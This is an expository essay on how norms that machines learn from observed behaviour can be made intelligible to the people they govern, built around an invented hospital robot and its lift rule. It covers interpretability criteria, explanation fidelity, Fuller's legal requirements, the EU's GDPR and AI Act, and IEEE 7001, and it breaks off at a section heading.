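# Making norms learned from behaviour intelligible to the people they govern

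## Norms, behaviour and the people a learned rule applies to

A norm is a rule that makes an action obligatory, permitted or forbidden in a given situation. Traffic laws are norms, and so are the rules about queuing or how loudly to talk in a library. Many norms are unwritten, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) points out that children pick up much of this knowledge without anyone setting out to teach them.

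Engineers have begun to build machines that acquire norms in a similar way, from records of what people do, approve of or rebuke. A machine's learned normative model is whatever it has inferred and uses to decide what is permitted. The model may be a list of rules, a graph, or the numerical weights of a neural network. The governed are the people whose conduct or treatment depends on the model, and many of them never operate the machine. They have an interest in knowing what it learned, but this is often hard to explain to them.

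### A robot and a hospital lift

In an invented example, a hospital buys a delivery robot to carry linen, meals and medicine between floors. Nobody programs it with rules about the lifts. Instead, it spends some months recording which lift the porters take, what they are carrying, who is waiting and who gets told off. From this record it learns to leave the patient lift free and use the slower service lift. If it is carrying urgent medicine, it may take the patient lift, unless a stretcher is waiting. Of the four combinations of cargo (urgent medicine or not) and stretcher (waiting or not), only one allows the robot to use the patient lift.

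Existing research has looked at similar cases. The Open Roboethics Institute's survey, *If a robot can’t share the elevator, should it yield?*, asked the public about a delivery robot that meets a person waiting for a lift and cannot safely ride with them. It also asked whether people's answers would change if the delivery were urgent, or if the person were in a wheelchair or carrying a box of heavy objects. *Hey, Robot! Don’t Cut in Line* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared robots that yield at the lift door, cut in, or board in order of arrival. It examined the effect on both the person at the door and the customer waiting for the delivery, since most earlier studies had considered only one of them. A designer picks the robot's rule in these cases, but nobody picked the hospital robot's rule.

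### Exceptions, and exceptions to those

Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with norms, writes **O** for obligation, **P** for permission and **F** for prohibition. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on machines that follow norms, sets out how the three relate. Forbidding an action is equivalent to obliging its omission (**F**p is equivalent to **O**¬p), and an action is permitted when there is no obligation to omit it (**P**p is equivalent to ¬**O**¬p). A norm can also carry a condition, so that **P**(p | q) permits p where q holds. The robot's basic rule is **F**(take the patient lift), and its first exception is **P**(take the patient lift | urgent medicine). Because the exception permits the patient lift but doesn't require it, a robot with urgent medicine that uses the service lift breaks no rule, though its choice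 may be unwise.

A norm of this kind is defeasible, meaning that it holds unless an exception applies, and the exception may have exceptions of its own. The prohibition on taking the lift gives way when the robot is carrying urgent medicine, but applies again if a stretcher is waiting. Logicians disagree about whether the robot violates the prohibition when it takes the lift under an exception. On one reading that Alcaraz describes, the prohibition stays in force and the robot violates it, even if any sensible person would excuse the violation. On the other, the exception removes the prohibition for that case, so there is no violation. The difference matters to a patient left waiting while the robot takes antibiotics upstairs, because on the first reading somebody may owe her an apology.

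The three categories also hide differences in strength. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, a conceptual paper by psychologists and computer scientists, points out that prohibitions in English range from "it is frowned upon" to "it is forbidden", and that people largely agree on how to rank these phrases by strength. The paper therefore suggests a scale from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (prescribed). Norms also depend heavily on their setting. When the paper's researchers asked people what one should do in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, 95% of the norms people named were specific to the scene. A rule such as "leave the lift free" is therefore of little use to a machine that hasn't also learned where and when it applies.

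### What people do and what they demand of each other

The same paper defines a norm as an instruction that enough people in a community follow and that enough of them demand each other follow. Queuing for coffee meets both conditions, while putting milk in it is a widespread preference, because plenty of people do it but nobody demands it.

Suppose nearly every porter in the hospital uses the east corridor because it is shorter, but nobody minds if a new colleague goes the other way. Nearly every porter also keeps linen trolleys out of the patient lift, and the ward sister reprimands any who don't. A log of movements would show two regularities of about equal strength, but only the one about trolleys is a norm. Philosophers mark the difference by distinguishing empirical expectations, about what others will do, from normative expectations, about what others think one ought to do. The Stanford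 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) takes this distinction from the work of Cristina Bicchieri. Morning tooth-brushing is common, but it isn't a social norm, because people would do it whatever they expected of their neighbours.

A norm can also affect people's behaviour when few of them do what it requires. The encyclopedia recounts an anthropologist's report on the Ik people, whose starving hunters went out alone to avoid sharing their prey. The norm of sharing shaped their behaviour even though there was hardly any sharing to observe. A learner that relies on how often people do something can therefore infer a norm that doesn't exist or miss one that does.

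Reprimands look like better evidence, and some theorists include them in the definition of a norm. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, call behaviour normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning, shared widely among strangers, encourages it or discourages the alternative. Sanctioning here includes telling a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, because the remark shifts the friend's sense of what prime ministers may do even if the prime minister never hears it. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* leaves sanctions out of its definition because some community might uphold a norm without ever needing them. Whichever definition is right, that possibility is a problem for a machine that learns by watching. If every porter on a ward complies, nobody is reprimanded, and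 a robot that looks only for reprimands will find no norm.

### Rules that nobody drafted

The more familiar way to give a machine norms is to write them down first. *Governance by Glass-box*, by Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, describes one way to do this. Designers start from a value such as fairness, state how they interpret it in this context, turn that interpretation into norms, and break the norms down into requirements on the system's inputs and outputs. Monitors can then check these requirements without examining the system's internal workings. A hospital that used this method would have a dated document that someone was responsible for. A nurse who wanted to know whether "urgent medicine" covers a late dose of painkillers could look it up, or find the person who wrote the phrase and complain.

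A norm inferred from conduct comes with no such document. Alcaraz says that when systems learn from large bodies of data or by trial and error, nothing guarantees what exactly they have learned, including which norm they favour when two conflict. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* criticises most of the learning methods it reviews because they pick up how to behave in line with a norm without forming any representation of it. The resulting agents "cannot express what they have learned" and can indicate only that an action came out best. The paper does mention some algorithms that learn explicit norms. But the description of the robot's rule given above may credit the robot with an explicit rule it doesn't have. The machine may contain only weights, and the sentence with its two "unlesses" would then be somebody's interpretation of them.

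People also follow norms they cannot fully explain. Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which people can put into words, from implicit ones, which guide behaviour but are hard to articulate. People who share a culture tend to agree on which acts break an implicit norm, but cannot state a consistent rule behind their judgements. The theory models human minds on large language models and places implicit norms in the network's weights. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, likewise observes that the reasons people give for their decisions are unlikely to reveal how their brains reached them. A porter asked why he let the lift go might well make up a reason, but a patient can argue with him and colleagues can correct him on the spot. People can challenge or correct a network's weights in this way only if someone builds the means to do so.

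### Transparency, intelligibility and fidelity

Transparency is the availability of true information about how a system decides. Intelligibility is the degree to which a given reader can understand that information and use it correctly, so it always depends on the reader. If the hospital published the robot's code and all its weights, the robot would be highly transparent but no more intelligible to a visitor at the lift door. Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks*, conclude that different people and uses call for different types of intelligibility, and that no single property covers them all. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, also reject any one-size-fits-all solution.

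Usage in the field is inconsistent. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), which describes a draft standard from the engineering association IEEE, uses "transparency" for both ideas. By its definition, the information must be honest, must be relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour, and must reach the recipient in a meaningful form. The paper reserves "explainability" for what non-experts can access. It seems better to name the two ideas separately, since a system can easily have one without the other.

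Fidelity is the degree to which an explanation matches what the system actually does. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) gives the usual measure for systems that return a yes or a no:

fidelity = cases in which explanation and system agree ÷ all cases examined

Fidelity depends heavily on which cases are counted. Suppose the robot reaches the patient lift 1,000 times, 40 of them with urgent medicine, and in 5 of those 40 a stretcher is waiting. The hospital puts up a sign saying "This robot uses the patient lift only for urgent medicine, and then always." The sign describes the robot's behaviour correctly in 995 cases, a fidelity of 99.5%. But it is wrong every time the robot has urgent medicine and a stretcher is waiting, which is when a patient would most want it to be right.

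An explanation can match a system's decisions without identifying what they are based on. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of software that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Such a model may use age and criminal history but not race. Because age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, an explanation that cites race can reproduce the predictions fairly well and still be wrong about how the model makes them. Similarly, if the hospital robot delivered urgent medicine mostly at night, "the robot takes the patient lift at night" would predict its behaviour well until it had to make an urgent delivery during the day.

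Rudin criticises post-hoc explanations, which people construct after the fact for a model that does not use them to decide. The alternative is a model with its explanation built in, such as a short list of rules that the robot consults at the lift door. Her main argument is that a post-hoc explanation cannot be perfectly faithful to the model, because if it were, it could replace the model. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a reader who cannot tell which 10% is wrong has reason to distrust all of it. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), which sets out the critics' case before answering it, reports that some explanation methods have produced intuitively reassuring accounts of untrained models.

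*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies that scientists routinely learn from idealised models, and that people can learn from a simplified explanation in the same way if they know where it departs from the truth. This is a fair reply for a researcher, who has time to study the departures, but it is weaker for someone on a stretcher who gets a single sentence. A built-in explanation does not guarantee understanding either. Lipton argues that an unwieldy rule list or a very deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network, if transparency means that a person could work through the whole model in reasonable time.

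### Who needs the explanation, and for what

*GFGE* (2026), a proposed framework for explanation methods, notes that developers, domain experts and affected users ask different questions of the same system. It adds that neither a transparent model nor a plausible post-hoc explanation automatically meets the recipient's need. For a learned norm, three kinds of reader matter most.

Operators run the system or work with it. The nurse who loads the robot has to predict whether it will reach the fourth floor in time, and know when to override it or carry the medicine up herself.

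Auditors, who check the system on behalf of others, need evidence they can test. This usually means giving them more material and simplifying it less. At the higher levels of their scheme, Winfield and colleagues would give safety certifiers source code and details of where the training data came from. Investigators would get a record of the events leading up to an accident, like the data from an aircraft's flight recorder.

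The people a learned rule applies to are the patients, visitors and porters who meet the robot at the lift. They want to know what it will do and why, and whether they have grounds to object. In some places the law gives them a claim to an explanation. Lipton adds that an explanation helps someone contest a decision only if its claims could turn out to be false and there is a way to change the decision when they are.

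Designers tend to consider the people a system governs last. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) discusses a clinician who receives an alert that a patient is at high risk. An explanation built around the clinician, who has to act on the alert, can shut out the patient, whom the decision affects most. The draft standard, which grades transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five groups, shows a similar tendency. IEEE has since issued it as a full standard, according to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. For users, Winfield and colleagues imagine a care robot that can answer "why did you do that?" and, at a higher level, "what would you do if I fell down?" For bystanders, the levels they describe begin with a requirement that nobody should mistake the machine for anything else, and go on to warnings about the data it collects. A visitor at the lift would learn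 that she is standing beside a robot and that it is recording, but not what it has learned about who goes first.

A patient on a stretcher who sees the lift doors close with the robot inside wants to know why it went in, whether it would do so again, and whether the porters it learned from would have done the same. She does not need to understand the network to learn that. Aler Tubella and colleagues hold that transparency should aim at enough information for safe use and human accountability, rather than complete comprehension. Even this is hard to achieve when nobody wrote the rule. Someone would have to answer her in words she can use, with an account that is true of the robot, that an auditor can check, and that gets the rule changed if she objects and turns out to be right.

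## What a learned norm must satisfy to count as intelligible

A designer can check whether people can understand a learned norm by inspecting the norm itself, counting its clauses and checking that its terms mean something to a reader. She can also give it to people and measure how well they use it. Philosophers and lawyers add other requirements, such as that a rule be public and stay the same long enough for people to plan around it. These criteria often conflict. Lipton asks anyone who calls a model interpretable to fix a specific definition first. Anyone who calls a norm intelligible should do the same and also specify the intended reader.

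### Inspecting the rule

In 2016, Lipton set out three structural criteria that researchers still use. A model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and work through every step to the output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each of its parts, including the inputs, has an intuitive explanation. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand how training arrives at a result. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts its candidate models by these criteria and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep the trees simulatable.

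The hospital robot's rule for the patient lift is easy to simulate because it has only two yes-or-no conditions. If the robot had instead learned a decision tree with ten conditions, the full tree could have 1,024 end points, far more than anyone can keep in mind. Settling a single trip, however, would take only ten questions. For this reason, Lipton suggests that simulatability may come in two forms, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the work needed for a single case. A patient who asks about one trip can follow ten questions, but an auditor who wants to know whether the robot would ever go ahead of a stretcher has to look at every branch.

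Researchers have not agreed on how to measure simulatability or decomposability. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports that earlier researchers asked people to estimate the output of a linear model and recorded how far off they were. Its own survey used multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and, for decomposability, asked how the formula would behave as one variable moved within an interval. In practice, then, measuring a structural criterion often means testing people.

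Decomposability depends on vocabulary. "Input 14 exceeds 0.62" and "a stretcher is within five metres" might describe the same condition, but only the second is useful to a visitor. Lipton points out that decomposability rules out models whose inputs are anonymous or heavily engineered. Familiar words can also mislead. If "urgent" in the robot's data means that somebody ticked a box on an order form, a visitor who takes it to mean that a patient is in danger will misread the rule.

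Numerical weights can also mislead because they depend on which other inputs the model includes. In Lipton's example, the association between flu risk and vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or a weak immune system. The hospital robot might likewise give a large weight to night-time if its inputs left out the cargo, and almost none if they included it. Anyone who read the weight alone would mistake an effect of the choice of inputs for a fact about night-time.

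Algorithmic transparency matters to the people a norm governs as well as to engineers. Engineers can prove that training a linear model will converge on a unique solution, but they generally can't prove this for modern deep learning. Suppose the hospital trains two robots on the same porters and the robots learn different rules about stretchers. The patients would have good reason to ask why, and nobody could point to anything in the porters' conduct that explained the difference.

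A designer usually can't satisfy all three criteria at once. Lipton observes that linear models often need heavily hand-engineered inputs to match the performance of a deep network, and these inputs make the models less decomposable. A deep network uses raw or lightly processed inputs that mean something to people, but it lacks algorithmic transparency. He adds that humans meet none of the three criteria.

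Many researchers treat a rule in formal logic as intelligible by default. In *STL*, a study of logical rules for autonomous systems, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) concluded that researchers seem to mean that most of the numbers in the rule have a stated meaning and, sometimes, that the rule is also not too large, though nobody specifies a limit. They found 25 papers that claimed people could interpret such rules, but none had tested the rules on anyone except the paper's own authors. Their own trial, with 62 people, did not support the claim.

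### When a shorter rule is harder to use

Designers have often used length as a rough guide to difficulty. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) mentions an early program for chess endgames that allowed only seven clauses, give or take two, in each definition, based on a hypothesis about the capacity of human short-term memory. But difficulty doesn't depend on length alone, as the paper's example from noughts and crosses shows.

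MIGO and MIPlain are programs that learn how to win at noughts and crosses. MIGO starts with only two concepts, a legal move and a won position. Its rule for winning in two moves is, in effect, to make a move after which the opponent cannot win at once and the player can win whatever the opponent replies. The rule is correct and uses very few concepts, but a player has to imagine each possible reply to apply it. MIPlain has one more concept, a "pair", meaning two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. Its rule is to make a move that leaves the player with two pairs and the opponent with none. A player who knows what a pair is can check this by looking at the board.

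Ai and colleagues quantify the difference. A variable has a cost of 1, and a compound expression has a cost of 1 plus the cost of everything in it, so a board of nine squares has a cost of 10. The cost of applying a rule is the sum over every expression that comes up in reaching an answer. Finding one legal move from a given board has a cost of 34, made up of 12 for the query, 21 for the query with its answer filled in and 1 for the result. MIPlain's rule has a lower cost than MIGO's except when the player can win immediately.

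The extra concept also has a price. The paper assumes that people learn a rule by searching among the possible ones, and that a larger vocabulary gives them more to search. It estimates the number of possible rules as

m^n × p^((1+j)n)

where p is the number of terms, m the number of sentence patterns, n the number of clauses and j the largest number of conditions in a clause. Take two patterns, two clauses and up to two conditions per clause. Three terms allow 2² × 3⁶ = 2,916 possible rules, and a fourth term raises this to 2² × 4⁶ = 16,384.

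The paper derives what it calls a cognitive window from these two quantities. If the space of possible rules is too large for the people concerned, the explanation will leave them worse off than working from examples would. If applying the rule takes at least as much work as solving the problem with the bare minimum of concepts, the explanation won't help them. Both limits are conjectures, though trials on games gave them some support. The size limit also varies with the population, so a hospital can't look up the right figure for its visitors.

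The hospital could shorten its rule in the same way. It might define a "priority load" as urgent medicine carried when no stretcher is waiting, and put up a sign saying that the robot uses the patient lift only with a priority load. This is shorter than the rule with two "unlesses", but the exception about stretchers is now inside the definition, where a visitor may never find it. A nurse who meets the robot every day would probably find the new term worth learning.

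### Michie's test

In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed judging learning systems by what they do for people. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) restates his three classes. A weak learner uses data to improve its predictions. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner communicates what it has learned to a person, whose performance then measurably improves. The hospital robot is a weak learner if it only gets better at choosing lifts, and a strong one if it can also print its rule. It's ultra-strong only if a nurse who reads the rule judges new situations better than she would have from the porters' log.

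Muggleton and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstration thirty years later, in 2018. They defined comprehensibility as the mean accuracy with which people from a given population can use a definition to classify new material, after studying the definition briefly and without seeing it again. The *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) reproduces this account. Using new material prevents people from simply reciting the examples they have seen. Because they cannot look at the definition again, the measure is partly a test of memory, so it suits a leaflet that a patient reads at admission better than a sign next to the lift, which people can reread.

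Ai and colleagues then defined the explanatory effect of a learned theory:

E_ex = C_ex − C

C_ex is the mean score of people who studied an explanation based on what the machine learned, and C is the mean score of people who studied only the raw examples. The explanation is beneficial if E_ex is above zero and harmful if it is below. A later version, in *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025), requires the two groups to be separate random samples from the same population. It also requires a positive value, along with appropriate statistical tests, for ultra-strong learning.

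In an invented example, the hospital recruits 60 visitors and randomly divides them into two groups of 30. One group studies a dozen entries from the porters' log, and the other reads a card that states the robot's rule. Everyone then puts the material away and judges whether the robot may take the patient lift in each of 20 new situations. On average, the log readers get 13 right (65%) and the card readers get 17 (85%).

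E_ex = 0.85 − 0.65 = +0.20

The card helped. If readers of a forty-clause version of the card averaged 11 out of 20, E_ex would be 0.55 − 0.65 = −0.10, and visitors would be better off with the log.

### What the score can hide

A score on this test, like fidelity, depends heavily on which situations the hospital chooses. If the hospital drew situations in the proportions the robot encounters, people who had read the sign that omits stretchers would score almost 100%. If it instead asked five questions about each of the four combinations, they would score 75%.

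The hospital also has to decide what counts as a correct answer. This is easy in a game, where the experimenters know the winning moves, but a learned norm may have no known correct answers. Suppose the robot has wrongly learned to ignore stretchers, and a card describes this accurately. Reading the card will lower people's scores if the hospital marks their answers against what the porters do, and raise their scores if it marks against what the robot does. A nurse who needs to predict the robot should care about the score based on the robot's behaviour. An auditor should want both scores, because a large gap between them is a sign that the robot has learned the wrong rule.

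An average can also hide harm to some readers. The card readers' 85% could come from twenty people who got everything right and ten who averaged 55%, which is below the average of those who saw only the log. If those ten had poor eyesight or spoke little English, the card would harm the people who most needed help, despite an overall E_ex of +0.20.

A score near zero doesn't always mean the explanation failed. Porters who have worked at the hospital for years would do well with or without the card, so the explanation would have no measurable effect on them even if they understood it perfectly. It's therefore worth reporting C_ex as well as the difference. Most patients will never see the log, and how often they are right after reading the card is what matters to them.

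Asking people whether they like an explanation is a risky substitute for checking these requirements. Lipton warns that a designer who optimises explanations to satisfy people may, deliberately or not, produce plausible ones that mislead. He compares this to university admissions, where journalists and social scientists have found talk of "leadership" or "originality" that disguised racial or gender discrimination. Ratings from language models seem no safer. In the 2025 trial by Ai and colleagues, language-model judges rated explanations written by language models above the alternatives, but those explanations gave people no advantage over learning by themselves.

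### What rules owe the people under them

Someone can pass a test on a rule that the hospital keeps secret from everyone else and will change tomorrow. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller illustrated such failures in *The Morality of Law* (1964) with the story of a king called Rex, who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. Rex decides every case afresh instead of making general rules, keeps his rules secret, applies them retroactively and words them so that nobody can understand them. He also contradicts himself, demands the impossible, changes the rules too often for anyone to adjust, and doesn't administer them as announced.

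Fuller's most relevant requirements for learned norms are publicity, clarity and constancy. His last requirement, that official action should match the declared rule, is close to fidelity. Fuller thought rules were worth publishing even if only one person in a hundred read them, partly because others often follow the example of those who know the rules, and partly because people can criticise a rule only if they can find it. In a hospital, the person who reads the rules might be a patient advocate.

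Constancy is the hardest of these requirements for a machine that learns. A robot that keeps learning from the porters will stay close to their current practice, but any update could change its rule. If the hospital retrained it every month and replaced the sign each time, the signs would be accurate, but a patient who comes in every six weeks would always be out of date. If the hospital froze the model for a year, she could learn the rule, though by the end of the year the porters might be doing something else.

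Publicity also has a drawback, because people adapt to rules they know about. Lipton describes how borrowers can improve their credit scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which doesn't make them more able to repay. Once the ward staff know that urgent medicine gets the faster lift, some may tick the "urgent" box for ordinary deliveries. The robot would then keep learning from records that its own published rule had distorted. This is a reason to check the labels as well as publish the rule, but a poor reason to keep the rule secret, since the staff would probably work it out anyway and only the visitors would not know it.

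In his 1965 review of the book, H. L. A. Hart objected to Fuller's claim that these requirements make up a morality of law. Hart saw them as principles for making rules effective, and pointed out that poisoning has such principles too. The same objection applies to machines. A robot might follow a public, clear and constant rule that puts clean linen for private patients ahead of anyone on a stretcher. The rule would be bad even if people understood it, but understanding it would at least give them a chance to notice that it was bad.

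### A right to an explanation

Fuller's requirements apply to rules in general, whereas Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) starts from the individual. She argues that people in hierarchical institutions they haven't freely chosen have an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. They need to know how the institution makes decisions about them so they can plan, press their own interests and hold someone responsible when things go wrong. Opaque decisions threaten this interest, and she thinks the burden of protecting it is tolerable. She concludes that people have a right to rule-based explanations of both what led to a decision and what is supposed to justify it.

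On this view, a patient who waits for a lift behind a robot has a stronger claim than a hotel guest who waits behind one delivering room service, since the guest can more easily go elsewhere. The patient's claim also extends to the rule behind the decision. If she knows only that the robot went in ahead of her once, she can complain about that decision, but she needs to know the rule to plan for next time or argue that the rule itself is wrong.

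In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), Seth Lazar instead argues that reasonably competent members of a political community must be able to determine whether those who hold power over them use it legitimately and with proper authority. The powerful must therefore be able to explain their decision-making, including the computer systems they use for it, to the community. A journalist or a patients' association could be a suitable reader of such an explanation, even if the patient on the stretcher couldn't follow it. Because Lazar's argument is mainly about the system of rule, an account of one person's case would not satisfy this duty.

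In *No Right to an Explanation*, Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg disagree with the whole approach. They distinguish several versions of such a right and argue that none of the usual considerations can ground the most plausible and popular ones. John Zerilli and colleagues objected in 2019 that critics hold machines to a higher standard than people, whose reasoning is also opaque. Lipton worries that demanding transparent models might win doctors' trust in the short term but prevent better health care later on.

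The double-standards objection works well against a right to simulate the robot's network, because nobody can simulate a porter's brain either. It's weaker against Vredenburgh's version, because colleagues can hold a porter to a rule whatever is going on in his head, and a patient could ask the hospital for a similar rule for its robot. Karlan and Kugelberg's challenge is harder to dismiss, but it concerns whether each person has a right to an explanation. A hospital might have good reasons to explain its robot's rule even if no single patient were entitled to demand it.

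### Data protection law and the ten-euro phone contract

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows data subjects, the people whose personal data an organisation processes, to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, and about the significance and likely consequences of those decisions. Article 12 requires the answer to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, in clear and plain language. The duty applies at least to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone a loan can qualify, but making them wait a few minutes for a lift almost certainly doesn't.

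Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the EU largely settled the matter on 27 February 2025 in Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't sufficiently creditworthy. She wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result.

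The Court held that she could require an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her personal data. The company could not meet this requirement by sending her a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step, because neither would be sufficiently concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result.

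That suggestion suits a person facing a single refusal, but it reveals only a small part of a norm. Suppose the hospital told the patient that the robot would have left the lift to her if it had been carrying linen. This would be true and would help her understand what happened, but she still would not know whether the robot gives way to stretchers when it has urgent medicine, or whether it did so this time. Someone who wants to challenge the rule has to ask about more than one change in the circumstances.

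Companies often object that an explanation would reveal a trade secret. The Court did not accept this as a general excuse, and ruled out national laws that deny access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The authority may therefore read the formula while the customer gets a plain explanation of it. This arrangement is sensible if someone at the authority checks that the explanation matches the formula.

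Article 15 and the judgment mainly help a person who asks about a decision in her own case. The GDPR also requires organisations to volunteer information about the logic of such decisions when they collect the data, or soon after they obtain it from someone else. That information has to be general, because no decision has been made yet. This requirement is the closest the regulation comes to publicity in Fuller's sense, though the information goes to data subjects, not the general public.

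### The AI Act's two readers

The EU's AI Act divides the task between two articles. Article 13 concerns the deployer, the organisation that uses a system, such as an employer whose software ranks job applicants by patterns in past hiring. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, providers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Their instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups and the data behind it. The employer therefore receives information about how the system behaves in general, but the article doesn't require anyone to pass it on to an applicant.

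Applicants have to rely on Article 86, a late addition to the AI Act. The Commission's original proposal gave no rights to the people affected by AI systems, according to AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024). Article 86, as published on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, now entitles them to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system from Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, has legal or similarly significant effects, and is one that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the rule in the GDPR, the article covers decisions that a human makes based on a machine's output.

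A rejected applicant could therefore learn why the employer turned her down. But she would have no claim under Article 86 to the norm the software applies to everyone else, which she might need to show that it disadvantages women who have taken parental leave. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the information must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. If courts agree, they may have to interpret "main elements" broadly.

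The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex postpones the main obligations for high-risk systems, including Article 13, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Article 86 is in a different chapter and keeps the general date of 2 August 2026, so the right it grants is formally in force.

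It's doubtful how much anyone can do with Article 86 yet. The article that defines which systems are high-risk is among those postponed. A transitional rule also exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market when the main obligations begin, unless the design changes significantly after that. Read literally, this rule would exempt an employer who uses today's software from Article 86 as well. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model under the exemption. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Regulators will have to decide whether relearning a norm from new behaviour counts as a significant design change.

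The hospital's patient gains very little from these rules. Annex III covers matters such as hiring, credit and policing, but not lift etiquette. The robot is also a machine, and the 2026 amendments move machinery to a part of the Act where only a few provisions apply directly. Instead, the Commission has to write equivalents of the high-risk requirements into the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. It must carry over the section that contains Article 13, so the hospital may eventually get better instructions, but it doesn't have to carry over Article 86.

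### What IEEE 7001 adds

The standard IEEE 7001-2021 has no legal force of its own, but it covers bystanders as well as users. It grades transparency separately for five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A designer can therefore give one robot a high level of transparency for investigators and a low one for bystanders, and anyone who reads the assessment can see the difference.

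The draft's levels for users, as described by Winfield and colleagues, cover both general rules and single decisions. Level 1 requires an accessible account of how the system usually behaves, with example scenarios, and level 2 requires interactive training material. A care robot that can explain what it has just done reaches level 3, and one that can also answer hypothetical questions reaches level 4. At level 5 the system explains itself continuously and adapts to what the user needs to know.

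Level 4 is the most interesting for a learned norm, because a person can explore the rule through hypothetical questions without reading it. A nurse could ask the robot what it would do with antibiotics on board and a stretcher at the door, then change one detail and ask again. Four questions would cover the robot's lift rule, but a rule with ten conditions could take up to 1,024. The draft describes no such function for bystanders.

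An assessor can confirm that the robot provides an answer, but the robot can reach a level without evidence that anyone understood the answer. A hospital could add a test of understanding of the kind Ai and colleagues propose. The table lists each criterion, the reader it mainly serves and a test for it. Fuller, Vredenburgh and Lazar did not propose tests, so the last column gives one possible test for each of their criteria.

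| Criterion | Main reader | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | Anyone who has to apply the norm; an auditor, for the whole of it | Give a person the inputs and compare her answer with the system's |
| Decomposability | Staff and auditors | Ask what each term refers to and what happens when one input changes |
| Algorithmic transparency | Auditors | Prove that training has a unique result, or retrain on the same record and compare |
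| Comprehensibility (Muggleton and colleagues) | A named population | Mean accuracy on new cases after brief study |
| Explanatory effect, E_ex (Ai and colleagues) | The same population, in two random groups | Subtract the score of those who saw only raw examples |
| Publicity (Fuller) | Everyone under the norm, and those who speak for them | An outsider tries to obtain the norm before it affects her |
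| Clarity (Fuller) | People under the norm | Several readers judge the same cases, and the tester checks whether they agree |
| Constancy (Fuller) | People who deal with the system repeatedly | Retest people who learned an earlier version |
| Informed self-advocacy (Vredenburgh) | The person whom a decision affects | Ask her which rule decided her case and what she could object to |
| Public accountability (Lazar) | The political community | Ask competent members whether they can tell if the use of power is legitimate |
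| GDPR Articles 12 and 15 | Data subjects | An authority or court judges whether the account is intelligible and covers the principles actually applied |
| AI Act Article 13 | Deployers | Check whether the instructions let a deployer interpret the output correctly |
| AI Act Article 86 | People affected by decisions based on Annex III systems | Check for a clear account of the system's role and the decision's main elements |
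| IEEE 7001 | Five groups, each with its own scale | Assess the level from 0 to 5 for each group |

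## How a norm is inferred from behaviour, and what the evidence leaves open

The robot's log covers a few months of porters' trips. For each trip, it records the cargo, the people waiting, the lift the porter took and any reprimand. Researchers have proposed several ways to infer a norm from such a record. These methods use different evidence, and their output may be a list of rules, a probability for each candidate rule or a score for each possible move. All of them have trouble with situations the porters never faced.

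### Counting trips and reprimands

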